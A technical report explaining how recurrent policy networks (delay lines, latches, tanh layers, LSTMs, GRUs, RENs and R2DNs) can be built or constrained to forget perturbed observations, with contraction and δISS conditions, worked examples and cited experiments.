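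Training may not find the delay line. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, study linear networks that receive one pulse and must reproduce its size after a delay. With a penalty only on large weights, the best network has a single slow mode, which is a leaky memory in continuous time. With a penalty only on activity, a long chain that passes the signal through many directions in turn is nearly optimal. Gradient descent from small initial weights finds the slow mode, so a builder who wants a delay line should put it into the architecture.

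Qian and Pehlevan also find that the activity-efficient networks are the most sensitive to noise. Those networks start with a weak signal and amplify it along the way, and the noise enters every unit. The delay line's error stays small because observation perturbations enter only at the first slot and the line doesn't amplify them. If an error of 0.1 could enter every slot at every step, the cue could accumulate a total error of 20 on its way through. A delay line therefore protects against a bad sensor but not against noise in the policy's own memory.

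A one-dimensional memory can also solve the task if an input stage filters out small values. Suppose the stage outputs zero for observations between −0.5 and 0.5 and moves all others 0.5 closer to zero. Perturbations of 0.1 then never reach the memory during the delay. A cue of +1 enters as 0.4 to 0.6 and, with λ = 0.99, decays to between 0.054 and 0.080 by step 200. The sign is always correct, and a readout that multiplies the value by 15 restores it to roughly 1. The network still contracts at the same rate because the input stage doesn't involve the hidden state.

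This works only because the cue is larger than the perturbations. A false observation of −1 at step 100 passes the input stage just as a cue would. Because it is more recent, it has a weight of 0.366, compared with 0.134 for the true cue, so the memory has the wrong sign.

### Forgetting without contraction everywhere

A network that forgets small perturbations doesn't have to be contracting. The latch from the first section,

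h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + x(t)),

flips for good after one large false observation, but near its resting states at about ±0.96 each update multiplies a small deviation by about 0.17, so the deviation shrinks sixfold per step. The latch recovers from small errors far faster than a leaky memory with λ = 0.9.

Sustained errors don't flip the latch either, if they are small enough. Suppose the latch starts at its upper resting state and every observation is −u. If u is below about 0.53, the state settles at a slightly lower positive value. If u is larger, the upper resting state disappears and the latch flips. No other sequence of errors of size at most u lowers the state more, because the update increases with both h and x. Errors of up to 0.1 therefore never push the state below 0.946, however long they last.

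The latch can do this because it expands differences near h = 0, where the update has slope 2. An expanding memory gives the most weight to its earliest input. In h(t+1) = 1.2h(t) + x(t), the effect of an initial cue of 1 stays about twice as large as the combined effect of all later perturbations of 0.1. The state in this linear example grows without limit, but tanh stops the growth in the latch.

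Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, analysed this neuron with a general recurrent weight and proved a theorem for larger systems. If each update multiplies differences between states by at most λ < 1 within distance d of the unperturbed trajectory, then additive inputs no larger than (1 − λ)d cannot push the state out of that neighbourhood. For the latch, with the best choice of d, the theorem guarantees safety for inputs up to 0.30, a little over half the true limit of 0.53.

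The property behind this theorem is *contraction within a region*. The contraction inequality needs to hold only for hidden states in a given set and inputs up to a given size, but the network must also stay in the set under those inputs. The latch has this property for hidden states from 0.9 to 1 and inputs of size at most 0.1. The lowest possible next state is tanh(1.8 − 0.1) ≈ 0.935, so the state remains in the region. The slope there never exceeds 0.25, so the latch contracts within the region with λ = 0.25 and K = 1. The same holds for the mirror region from −1 to −0.9. Perturbations fade within each region, and the latch stores the bit by which region its state is in.

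A network can also store more than one bit. *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) notes that any number of stable resting states gives a robust discrete memory. *A Neurodynamical Model for Working Memory* describes an echo state network that tracks the nesting level of brackets in a stream of noisy, handwriting-like input. Its memory states correspond to attractors, which are states the network returns towards. A counter with a fixed maximum can therefore be built from a network that is not contracting everywhere.

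Such memories are hard to train. The sixfold shrinkage that removes perturbations also shrinks the gradient needed to learn what to store. When Bengio and colleagues trained a single latching neuron by gradient descent, it seldom learned the task if the noise was strong or the initial recurrent weight was small, even on sequences of 20 steps. Longer sequences made learning extremely difficult. Contracting networks have the same problem. With λ = 0.9 and K = 1, the gradient shrinks to less than a billionth of its original size over 200 updates.

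A guarantee within a region also doesn't cover faults that push the state out of that region. If zeros follow, one false observation larger than about 1.9, with the opposite sign to the stored bit, flips the latch permanently. The builder can reduce this risk by making the policy clip every observation to between −1 and 1. The latch can then still return to +0.96 after one or two consecutive observations of −1, but a third flips it. The clipped latch therefore recovers from any fault of at most two steps, whatever value the sensor reports, if the observations around it are correct. A real cue must last at least three steps, or four if perturbations of 0.1 oppose it.

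Paaßen and colleagues combine a contracting network with a separate memory and a trained classifier that determines when to save and restore the hidden state. The system can therefore recognize all regular languages, including the one that a contracting network alone cannot. But the first visit to a memory address writes to it, and nothing erases the entry later, so an error is permanent if a false observation triggers that first write.

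### Choosing the property to demand

A builder can settle the question before choosing an architecture.

1. List what the policy must remember. Look for two histories after which the same observations call for different actions. Whatever distinguishes the two histories is something the policy must store.
2. For each item, find the longest time T between the last observation that shows it and the last action that depends on it. If the hidden state resets at the end of each episode, T can't exceed the length of an episode.
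3. Write down how a true cue differs from the worst perturbation, whether in size, duration or timing, or because a second sensor confirms it. Some sensitivity is unavoidable if the output is continuous. Twenty changes of 0.1 turn a cue of −1 into +1 and must together change the answer by 2, so at least one of them changes it by 0.1 or more. A good input stage places this sensitivity at values that true observations never take, even when perturbed.
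4. Choose the property to demand from the table below.

| What the task needs | What to demand |
|---|---|
| The last few dozen observations determine the action | Contraction at a rate that meets the required recovery time, or a policy that receives a window of observations |
| T is long but limited | A delay line, or contraction behind an input stage that blocks perturbations; in either case c_h K L λᵀ must be at least 1 |
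| T is unlimited, and true cues are larger or last longer than any perturbation | Contraction within a region for each stored value, with proof that permitted perturbations can't move the state out of it |
| T is unlimited, and a perturbation can look exactly like a cue | A change to the task, such as a repeated cue or a second sensor, because no property of the network is enough |

Many policies must store items with different values of T. A robot may need its recent velocity for a second and its assigned destination for the whole mission. The builder can keep the destination in a few latching coordinates and require the rest of the hidden state to contract whenever those coordinates are the same in both runs. A robustness claim for such a policy should give the recovery time of the contracting part and, separately, the smallest fault that can change the stored destination.

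## Constraining ordinary recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs

Someone who already has a working recurrent policy may prefer to keep its architecture and restrict its weights. For a plain tanh layer, the restriction is a single inequality. LSTMs and GRUs are harder to constrain because their gates multiply one changing quantity by another, so the guarantee also depends on the range of the observations.

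### A tanh layer with a small recurrent matrix

Take the layer h(t+1) = tanh(Wh(t) + Ux(t) + b) and two runs with the same observations. The terms Ux(t) + b are equal in both runs and cancel when we subtract one from the other. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so tanh can't move two numbers further apart. Therefore

|h′(t+1) − h(t+1)| ≤ |W(h′(t) − h(t))| ≤ ‖W‖ |h′(t) − h(t)|,

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. If ‖W‖ < 1, the layer contracts with λ = ‖W‖ and K = 1. The proof requires nothing of U, b or the size of the observations.

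Gradient descent won't keep ‖W‖ below 1 by itself. The usual remedy is *projection*, which means factoring W by singular value decomposition after every gradient step, lowering each singular value above a chosen limit (say 0.95) to that limit, and multiplying the factors back together. The result is the allowed matrix closest to the one the gradient step produced. Projecting only once, at the end of training, would abruptly change a network that had come to depend on the larger values. Miller and Hardt trained their stable networks with this kind of projection.

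### Tests that accept more networks

Many contracting layers fail the norm test. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), used earlier to show overshoot, has a largest singular value of 2.06. A tanh layer with this matrix still contracts, because every update after the first at least halves the remaining difference.

An alternative is to measure distance by the largest difference in any component. The matching matrix norm, ‖W‖∞, is the largest row sum of absolute values, so projection works row by row. With a limit of 0.9, the row (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.6, −0.3, 0), because every entry moves 0.2 towards zero, or stops at zero if it gets there first. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, project one of their recurrent matrices this way. Neither norm is smaller for every matrix. The matrix with rows (0.42,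 −0.85) and (0.82, 0.36) has a largest row sum of 1.27 but a largest singular value of 0.96, while for rows (0.9, 0) and (0.9, 0) the figures are 0.9 and 1.27. Converting a row-sum guarantee back to Euclidean distance introduces an overshoot K of √n for n units, which is 8 for a layer of 64.

A more flexible test gives each unit its own weight in the distance, which makes P in the earlier notation a diagonal matrix. For the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), a weight of 37 on the squared difference in the second unit certifies λ = 0.6 with K ≈ 6.1. P has to be diagonal so that a difference cannot grow when tanh shrinks one of its components and leaves another alone, as it may do. With P = (1, −0.9; −0.9, 1), for example, the difference (1, 1) has a squared size of 0.2, but if tanh flattens the second component to zero, the squared size rises to 1.

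D'Amico and colleagues prove that a network of this kind is δISS if some such P makes WᵀPW − P negative definite, meaning that W alone shrinks every difference in the P distance. If the activation can be steeper than 1, its maximum slope multiplies the rows of W. P may have nonzero off-diagonal entries between units without a nonlinearity. They also prove that every echo state network that passes the norm test passes this one, and give a two-neuron example that passes although its norm is 1.14. The best P for that example certifies λ ≈ 0.88 with K ≈ 2.1.

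Checking a trained network this way is a convex problem, which standard solvers handle reliably. Training is harder because W and P change together. *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks* (2026) avoids this difficulty for a class of networks whose training is also convex, so the δISS condition can be added as an ordinary constraint. The condition can apply to both the parts of a modular model and the whole model.

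### What the gates do

A *gate* is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies another vector component by component. Each gate is a sigmoid layer, for example f = σ(W_f x + U_f h + b_f). An LSTM carries two vectors, a cell c and an exposed state h, so its full hidden state is the pair (c, h). It updates them by

c(t+1) = f ∘ c(t) + i ∘ g,  h(t+1) = o ∘ tanh(c(t+1)),

where ∘ is multiplication by component. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell survives, the input gate i how much new content enters, and the output gate o how much of the cell the rest of the network sees. The new content is g = tanh(W_g x + U_g h + b_g).

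A GRU has no separate cell. Its update gate z mixes old and new content, and a reset gate r decides how much of the old state the new content may use:

h(t+1) = z ∘ h(t) + (1 − z) ∘ g,  g = tanh(W_g x + U_g(r ∘ h) + b_g).

Each cell of an LSTM is a leaky memory whose leak the network adjusts at every step. If f never depended on h, two runs with the same observations would have the same leak. But two runs with different hidden states have different gates, and the difference between gates multiplies whatever the cell holds:

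f′c′ − fc = f′(c′ − c) + (f′ − f)c.

The last term has no limit unless c has one.

### The LSTM condition, and where bounded inputs enter

Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, obtain the missing limit by assuming that every component of the observation stays between −x_max and x_max. The components of h lie between −1 and 1 by construction. The input to a forget gate therefore can't exceed the sum of the absolute input weights times x_max, the absolute recurrent weights and the absolute bias. The sigmoid of the largest such sum over all units is f_max, an upper limit on every forget gate. The same calculation gives i_max, o_max and g_max. A cell that starts within

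c_max = i_max g_max / (1 − f_max)

then stays within it.

With these limits and the fact that a sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼, the distances between two runs with the same observations satisfy

|Δc(t+1)| ≤ f_max |Δc(t)| + α |Δh(t)|,
|Δh(t+1)| ≤ o_max |Δc(t+1)| + q |Δh(t)|,

where α = ¼‖U_f‖ c_max + i_max ‖U_g‖ + ¼‖U_i‖ g_max and q = ¼‖U_o‖ tanh(c_max). Substituting the first line into the second gives a 2-by-2 matrix A with rows

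(f_max, α) and (o_max f_max, o_max α + q).

Each step multiplies the pair of distances by at most A. If the *spectral radius* ρ of A, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is below 1, both distances shrink to zero and the LSTM is δISS. Terzi and colleagues also write the condition as inequalities that need no eigenvalues. Rearranged, they require q < 1 and

o_max α < (1 − f_max)(1 − q).

The left side describes how a difference in the cell state feeds back into the cell through h, and the right side is the guaranteed leak.

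The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that every gate reaches its limit at the same moment and that all effects add up, whatever their signs. It can also classify a cell that forgets quickly as one that forgets slowly. For example, a forget gate with small weights and a bias of −5 stays near 0.007 and erases the cell almost at once, but the formula gives f_max ≥ 0.993 because it uses the absolute value of the bias.

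### The forget gate limits the certified rate

The entries of A are never negative, so its spectral radius ρ is at least as large as each of its diagonal entries. Hence ρ ≥ f_max, the largest possible forget-gate value, and no certificate of this form can guarantee a per-step decay factor below f_max. If the gate's largest possible input is 5, f_max is σ(5) ≈ 0.993, which corresponds to a half-life of about 103 steps.

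Wide layers reach such values easily. A row of 64 recurrent weights of size 0.1 adds up to 6.4, which raises f_max to 0.998 and the half-life to about 417 steps, even if the gate never comes near 0.998 in use.

A slow forget gate also forces the other recurrent connections to be very weak. With f_max = 0.993, the right-hand side of the rearranged condition is at most 0.0067. Since i_max and o_max are never below 0.5, ‖U_g‖ must be below 0.027. An LSTM that passes the test with such a gate is nearly a set of separate leaky memories whose leak rates depend on the observations.

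The limit takes a similar form in a GRU. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, assume observations between −1 and 1 and measure distance by the largest component. For two runs with the same observations, the difference in one component after an update is

z′(h′ − h) + (1 − z′)(g′ − g) + (z′ − z)(h − g).

Let R = ‖U_g‖∞(r_max + ¼‖U_r‖∞), which limits how much the new content can magnify a difference, and Q = ¼‖U_z‖∞(1 + g_max), which limits the effect of unequal update gates. The GRU is δISS if

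R + Q/(1 − z_max) < 1,

and its certified rate is then λ = z_max + (1 − z_max)R + Q, which is never below z_max. The formula assumes that the reset gate acts on h before the multiplication by U_g. PyTorch's built-in GRU applies it afterwards, so the condition needs an extra term for the recurrent bias there.

### Tightening the limits step by step

The LSTM limits assume that h can reach 1, which is usually far too high. Once c_max and o_max are known, no component of h can exceed η = o_max tanh(c_max), which is less than 1. Yoshihara and colleagues therefore replace 1 with η, recompute the gate limits to get a smaller c_max and a smaller η, and repeat. Each round yields an *invariant set*, a region that the hidden state can't leave once inside, and each set lies within the previous one. They prove that ρ never rises from one round to the next. The hidden state has to start inside the final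 set, which always contains the usual starting point of zero. They also keep the sign of the gate biases and replace negative totals with zero, so the gate with a bias of −5 gets a limit of about 0.5 instead of 0.993.

A one-unit network shows how much this can matter. Suppose its four input weights are all 0.05, its recurrent weights are all 0.5, its biases are all zero and x_max = 1.

| | First round | After convergence |
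|---|---|---|
| Largest possible h | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| f_max | 0.634 | 0.517 |
| c_max | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Spectral radius ρ | 0.974 | 0.662 |
| Half-life in steps | 26.5 | 1.7 |

With zero input, the true rate near this network's resting state is 0.625, so the refined limit is close to the best possible. The half-life falls by a factor of 16, even though the spectral radius falls by only about a third.

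### A recovery time from the weights alone

As with the 64 tanh units earlier, the diameter of the invariant set can replace the deviation at the first clean step, provided that the faulty readings stayed within the assumed range. For an LSTM with n_c cells, the diameter is at most D = 2√n_c √(c_max² + η²). For a single-layer LSTM with readout matrix U_y and tolerance e, the recovery time is then at most the smallest n for which

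‖U_y‖ μ(t) ρᵗ D ≤ e for every t ≥ n.

The factor μ(t) acts as the overshoot. It comes from the entries of A and levels off as t grows if the eigenvalues of A differ in size. The formula needs no data. In the one-unit example, with a readout weight of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 176 steps in the first round and 6 after convergence. The smaller ρ alone would reduce the bound to 12 steps, and the smaller D halves that to 6.

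Adding layers slows the guaranteed recovery. Errors in one layer pass into the next while the errors in both are decaying, so the formula for two layers multiplies part of the decay by t + 1.

To obtain a network with a short recovery time, Yoshihara and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

loss + w · max(ρ − 1 + m, 0).

They write the margin as ε, but this report uses m to avoid confusion with the size of a perturbation. The weight w sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when ρ ≤ 1 − m, so a larger m requires faster forgetting to avoid the penalty.

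### Two experiments

The first experiment tested the refinement on 20 LSTMs with random weights and one unit each. The researchers fed each network a constant input of 0.5, raised it to 1.0 for a single step and measured how long the output took to recover. Twenty rounds of refinement cut ρ by 32% on average, and the guarantee then covered all 20 networks, including some it had not covered at first. The bound on recovery time also moved closer to the measured time. The averages count an infinite bound as 100 steps, so the size of that improvement depends partly on this choice. The networks were also an easy case because they had only one unit and small input weights.

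In the second experiment, an LSTM with 22 cells predicted the water levels in two connected tanks from the pump signal and noisy level readings. As m rose from 0.1 to 0.5, recovery became faster and the prediction error grew. The refinement tightened the bound much less than it had for the one-unit networks.

In another test on the same tanks, with m = 0.05, the researchers raised both level readings by 1.0 for 11 steps. They compared the penalized network with an unpenalized baseline and with networks trained on data containing random pulses.

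| | Baseline | Best result among pulse-trained networks | Penalized, m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error without the fault | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Recovery time relative to the penalized network | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Largest deviation caused by the fault | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Finite recovery bound | No | No | Yes |

The penalized network recovered fastest, but its peak deviation was seven times the baseline's. The penalty acts on ρ and does not directly limit L, the sensitivity of the update to its input. Limiting the peak therefore requires constraining L as well. The certified bound on recovery time is safe, but it was about 22 times the measured value, so it is a poor prediction of actual recovery time.

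### Conditions published since 2023

*Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks* (2023) extends the δISS conditions to LSTMs with several layers and tests them on measurements from a brake-by-wire system. *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the test to f_max + i_max‖U_g‖∞ < 1, which doesn't involve the output gate. This test certifies only ISS, so an LSTM that passes it isn't guaranteed to forget perturbed observations.

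Researchers have found it hard to extend the weighted-distance tests to gated networks. In *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*, Hilgert and Schwung (2025) explain that the less conservative tests for Lur'e systems need a linear system connected to a fixed nonlinearity. A gate breaks this structure because it multiplies two signals that both depend on the hidden state. Hilgert and Schwung therefore change the gating so that the update is linear apart from a fixed nonlinearity, and they report accuracy similar to that of GRUs and LSTMs on a NASA benchmark. They certify that the control loop returns to an equilibrium, which is again a weaker property than contraction.

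De Carli and colleagues (2026) derive a δISS condition for the *minimal gated unit*, a GRU in which a single gate f replaces the update and reset gates: h(t+1) = (1 − f) ∘ h(t) + f ∘ g. The network needs a third fewer parameters than a GRU of the same size, but the condition is still much stricter than necessary. If the gate doesn't depend on the hidden state, the condition becomes f_max + f_max²‖U_g‖∞ < 1, which allows ‖U_g‖∞ up to 0.50 when f_max = 0.73. It allows 1 − f and f to both be as large as 0.73, although they always add up to 1. Treating the update as a weighted average of h(t) and g proves contraction for ‖U_g‖∞ up to 1.37.

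That paper also compares ways of meeting the condition, over 30 training runs on a simulated chemical reactor. Without a constraint, neither the minimal gated units nor the GRUs met their conditions at any point in training. One reason is that gate biases are commonly initialized to 1, which puts f_max at 0.73 or more before training begins. A penalty kept the minimal gated unit within its condition for 80% of the training epochs in the median run. Adjusting the initial weights to satisfy the condition before training, which took a few seconds, raised this to 85%. Adding projection to the penalty raised it above 90% but clearly reduced accuracy. The projection guarantees only ISS, because the set of weights that meet the δISS condition isn't convex and projecting onto it would take too long.

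The constrained networks were also less accurate on measured data. On recordings from an electronic circuit that imitates a vibrating mass, the constrained minimal gated unit had an error of 6.88 millivolts, compared with a published 2.80 for an unconstrained GRU. A GRU trained with the δISS penalty had an error of 24.38 millivolts. All these experiments train networks to predict a physical system from recorded data. The guarantees apply equally to a policy network, but the accuracy figures are little guide to how much reward a constrained policy would lose.

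### How the guarantee can fail in practice

Observations can leave the assumed range. Reinforcement learning code often normalizes them by a running mean and standard deviation, which doesn't bound them, and a broken sensor may report any value. In a GRU, a large enough reading can hold the update gate near 1, and the network then keeps whatever it has stored for as long as the reading lasts. In an LSTM, such a reading can hold the forget gate open while each cell grows by up to 1 per step, so recovery starts outside the invariant set and can take longer than the bound. The remedy is to clip every observation to the range from −x_max to x_max before it enters the network, in both training and use. Clipping never increases the difference between two observations, so it doesn't weaken any of the bounds.

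A network can also fail the test even though it forgets quickly. The unpenalized two-tank LSTM recovered from its fault, but its ρ was about 1.5 × 10¹¹. ρ can get this large because c_max grows roughly as e to the power of the largest possible gate input, so an input limit of 25 is enough. So a ρ above 1 isn't evidence that a network is unstable, and comparing two such values doesn't show which network forgets faster.

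Finally, a penalty may still be positive when training ends. Gradient descent balances it against the task loss, so ρ can settle above its target, or even above 1 if the margin is small. The target can also be too strict. Since ρ is at least f_max, and f_max is at least 0.5, an LSTM can meet a margin of 0.5 only if no forget gate ever exceeds 0.5. De Carli and colleagues check the condition whenever they evaluate the network during training, and save the weights only if the condition holds and the validation error has improved. The builder should repeat the check on the weights that the deployed policy will use, because rounding them to lower precision can make a network with a narrow margin violate the condition.

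## Building networks that contract for every parameter value

The conditions on tanh layers, LSTMs and GRUs each define a set of allowed weights, and any gradient step can move the weights outside that set. Projecting them back can reduce accuracy, and penalizing violations may not eliminate them by the end of training. A *direct parameterization* avoids both problems by using a formula that turns any vector of real numbers into network weights that meet the condition. Gradient descent can then adjust those numbers without restriction, and the network remains contracting throughout training.

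Two families of networks with such a formula are the recurrent equilibrium network (REN) and its faster relative, the robust recurrent deep network (R2DN). A group at the University of Sydney developed both and ran most of the tests described below.

### The equations of a REN

A REN keeps its memory separate from its neurons. The hidden state h has n components, and a layer of q neurons has inputs v and outputs w. At each step,

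v = C₁h + D₁₁w + D₁₂x + b_v,  w = σ(v),
h(t+1) = A h + B₁w + B₂x + b_h,
a = C₂h + D₂₁w + D₂₂x + b_a.

A REN is linear apart from its biases and its activation function σ, which acts on each neuron separately. With suitable weights, it becomes an ordinary recurrent layer, any stable linear system, or the delay line from earlier.

The unusual term, D₁₁w, makes the neurons depend on one another within a single time step, so w appears on both sides of its equation. Such a layer is called *implicit*, and the computer has to solve for w before it can update h. The term also adds depth. If D₁₁ feeds a first group of neurons into a second and the second into a third, the layer is an ordinary deep network. D₁₁ can also contain loops.

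With loops, the equation may have no solution or several. Take one ReLU neuron, w = max(0, dw + c). For d = 2 and c = −1, both w = 0 and w = 1 are solutions, while for d = 2 and c = 1 there is none. For any d below 1 there is exactly one. The general condition is that some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes

2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ

positive definite, meaning that zᵀMz > 0 for every nonzero vector z, where M is the matrix in question. (Λ is the usual symbol in these papers and has nothing to do with the rate λ.)

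Even when the solution is unique, repeatedly inserting the last value into the formula can fail to find it. With d = −5 and c = 6, the solution is w = 1, but this procedure gives 0, 6, 0, 6 and so on. Revay and colleagues therefore use a different iterative method, Peaceman–Rachford splitting. For training, they obtain the gradient at the solution from a linear equation instead of differentiating through the iterations.

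The *acyclic* REN avoids the iterations. Its D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below the diagonal, so neuron 1 depends on no other neuron, neuron 2 only on neuron 1, and so on. A unique solution w therefore always exists, and one pass down the rows computes it exactly. Barbara and colleagues show in the R2DN paper that a similar pass up the rows gives the gradients.

### The contraction condition

Take two hidden states with the same observation and write Δ for the difference between the two runs. The observation and the biases cancel, leaving

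Δh(t+1) = AΔh + B₁Δw,  Δv = C₁Δh + D₁₁Δw.

What remains to be controlled is Δw. If the slope of σ always lies between 0 and 1, each Δwᵢ is some fraction between 0 and 1 of Δvᵢ. It follows that

Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ) ≥ 0

for every neuron. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid meet this requirement. GELU, a common smooth alternative to ReLU, does not, because its slope reaches about 1.13 and is negative in places.

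Now measure distance with a positive definite matrix P, as before, and require

|AΔh + B₁Δw|²_P < λ²|Δh|²_P − 2 Σᵢ ℓᵢ Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ),

where the ℓᵢ are the diagonal entries of Λ. The sum is never negative in a real pair of runs, so dropping it only weakens the inequality. What is left says that the P distance shrinks by at least the factor λ in one step.

The condition must hold for every Δh and Δw that are not both zero, including values of Δw that σ could never produce, so it excludes some contracting networks. Requiring it for all these values also reduces the condition to whether one matrix built from the weights, P, and Λ is positive definite, which a computer can check directly.

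The same inequality rules out a second solution to the implicit layer. Two solutions w and w′ for the same h and x would have Δh = 0, so the right-hand side would be zero or negative, while the left-hand side can't be negative. A REN that meets the contraction condition therefore needs no separate check of the implicit layer.

Checking given weights is easy, but training has to find the weights, P and Λ together, and these unknowns multiply one another. The set of allowed weights is also not convex. Manchester and colleagues illustrate this with the matrix used earlier to explain overshoot, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), and its mirror image, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5). Both are stable, but their average is unstable because it has an eigenvalue of 1.25.

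### Removing the constraint

The remedy is to describe the same network with redundant parameters. Multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the neuron equation by Λ, and let training choose the products F = EA, B̃₁ = EB₁, C̃₁ = ΛC₁ and D̃₁₁ = ΛD₁₁. Write P as EᵀS⁻¹E, with S another positive definite matrix. The network contracts with rate λ if the matrix H with block rows

(E + Eᵀ − S/λ², −C̃₁ᵀ, Fᵀ),
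(−C̃₁, 2Λ − D̃₁₁ − D̃₁₁ᵀ, B̃₁ᵀ),
(F, B̃₁, S)

is positive definite. No two unknowns multiply each other in H any more. The step that achieves this replaces λ²P by E + Eᵀ − S/λ², which is never larger.

Instead of choosing weights and testing H, Revay and colleagues choose H and read off the weights. For any square matrix X whatever, let

H = XᵀX + κI,

with κ a tiny positive constant. (The papers call it ε.) For any nonzero vector z, zᵀHz = |Xz|² + κ|z|², which is above zero. So H is positive definite for every X, and there is nothing left to enforce. Then:

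- F, B̃₁ and S are the three blocks in the bottom row of H, and C̃₁ is minus the first block in the middle row.
- E = ½(H₁₁ + S/λ² + Y − Yᵀ), where Y is another free matrix. The Y terms cancel in E + Eᵀ, so they add flexibility without affecting the condition.
- In an acyclic REN, Λ is half the diagonal of the middle block H₂₂, and D̃₁₁ is minus the part of H₂₂ below the diagonal. A full REN has extra free parameters for Λ and for the rest of D̃₁₁.
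- Dividing by E and Λ gives A, B₁, C₁ and D₁₁.

The remaining weights, B₂, D₁₂, C₂, D₂₁, D₂₂ and the biases, do not appear in H, so training can set them to any value. L therefore has no upper bound, and γ, though always finite, can be very large.

X has 2n + q rows and columns, so for 75 state components and 150 neurons it already contains 90,000 numbers. The other main computational burden is computing E⁻¹. In reinforcement learning, a policy acts many times between updates, so *RobustNeuralNetworks.jl* (Barbara, Revay and colleagues, 2023) recommends computing the weights once after each update and storing them. The loss calculation must still include the conversion from X to the weights, because otherwise the gradient with respect to X is zero.

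### Choosing λ and γ

To impose a rate, the builder puts the chosen λ in the formula for E. Where this formula has S/λ², the original REN paper has S/α. That paper uses the squared-distance convention described earlier, so a builder who copies its formula gets λ = √α. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, states the condition with the square in the right place.

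The Julia package RobustNeuralNetworks.jl sets the upper bound on the rate to 1 by default, according to its *Model Parameterisations* documentation. A network trained with this default contracts, but its rate could be 0.9 or 0.99999. The builder can find a certified rate afterwards by keeping P and Λ fixed and lowering λ until the inequality fails. Setting λ below 1 from the start is safer, partly because it leaves a real margin in 32-bit arithmetic, where the default κ of 10⁻¹² is too small to change a number near 1.

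The parameterization doesn't limit K, so the builder has to calculate it from P after training. One trained network described at the end of this section had K ≈ 3.03 with a rate bound of 0.9, which adds about 11 steps to its recovery bound. If a policy must reduce a deviation to 1% within 50 clean steps, λ = 0.91 is enough when K = 1, but λ has to be about 0.89 when K = 3. It therefore helps to set λ a little lower than the value calculated for K = 1.

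A prescribed Lipschitz bound γ needs an inequality that includes the observations and actions:

|Δh(t+1)|²_P − |Δh(t)|²_P ≤ γ|Δx(t)|² − |Δa(t)|²/γ.

Summing this over time for two runs that start from the same hidden state makes the left-hand side telescope to the final squared distance, which can't be negative. The total of |Δa|² is therefore at most γ² times the total of |Δx|², which is the definition of γ.

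The construction first makes the direct path from observation to action small enough by setting D₂₂ = γZ, where Z is a matrix that stretches no vector. With one observation and one action, Z is the number (1 − m)/(1 + m) for some positive m, so it lies between −1 and 1. The construction then adds terms to XᵀX + κI that grow with the input and output weights and with 1/γ. These terms enlarge E, and dividing the weights by a larger E shrinks them again. A builder can fix both λ and γ in advance, or learn γ during training. If γ is learned, the guarantee is only for its final value, so the loss should include a penalty on γ.

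### R2DN: a deep network without the implicit layer

An R2DN has the equations of a REN with two changes. D₁₁ is zero, so there is nothing to solve, and a whole feedforward network φ replaces the layer of separate activations:

w = φ(v), with |φ(v′) − φ(v)| ≤ |v′ − v|.

In other words, φ must have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Direct parameterizations exist for many such networks, including fully connected, convolutional, residual and some transformer-like ones. One simple method divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value.

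The contraction proof is shorter than for the REN. Suppose the linear part satisfies

|Δh(t+1)|²_P − |Δh(t)|²_P < |Δw|² − |Δv|²

whenever Δh and Δw are not both zero. Since |Δw| never exceeds |Δv|, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the distance shrinks. Control engineers call this a *small-gain* argument: a loop is stable if no signal can grow on its way round.

Small-gain tests tend to be too strict for fixed components. Barbara and colleagues point out that training shapes both parts of the loop here, so the learned weights can include any rescaling of v and w that would make the test less strict.

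The direct parameterization again begins with a free matrix X, now with only 2n rows and columns, and with C₁ and B̃₁ = EB₁ also free:

H = XᵀX + κI + (C₁ᵀC₁, 0; 0, B̃₁B̃₁ᵀ),
E = ½(H₁₁ + H₂₂ + Y − Yᵀ),  A = E⁻¹H₂₁,  B₁ = E⁻¹B̃₁.

The semicolon separates the two block rows of the added matrix.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Let the hidden state be a single number and let φ have one input and one output. Choose X with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), C₁ = 1 and B̃₁ = 1, and neglect κ. Then XᵀX has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Adding C₁² = 1 and B̃₁² = 1 on the diagonal gives H with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), so

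E = ½(2 + 3) = 2.5,  A = 1/2.5 = 0.4,  B₁ = 1/2.5 = 0.4.

With B₂ = D₁₂ = 1 and no biases, the update is

h(t+1) = 0.4h(t) + 0.4φ(h(t) + x(t)) + x(t).

The slope of φ lies between −1 and 1, so the slope of the update in h lies between 0 and 0.8. The network therefore contracts with λ = 0.8 and K = 1 for every φ learned in training.

Any other choice of parameters would also have worked. The largest possible slope is (|H₂₁| + |B̃₁C₁|)/E. |B̃₁C₁| is at most half the sum of the squares of B̃₁ and C₁, and |H₂₁|, the product of two columns of X, is at most half the sum of their squared lengths. The numerator is therefore at most half the sum of all the squares on the diagonal of H, which is E. So the slope is at most 1, and κ makes it less than 1.

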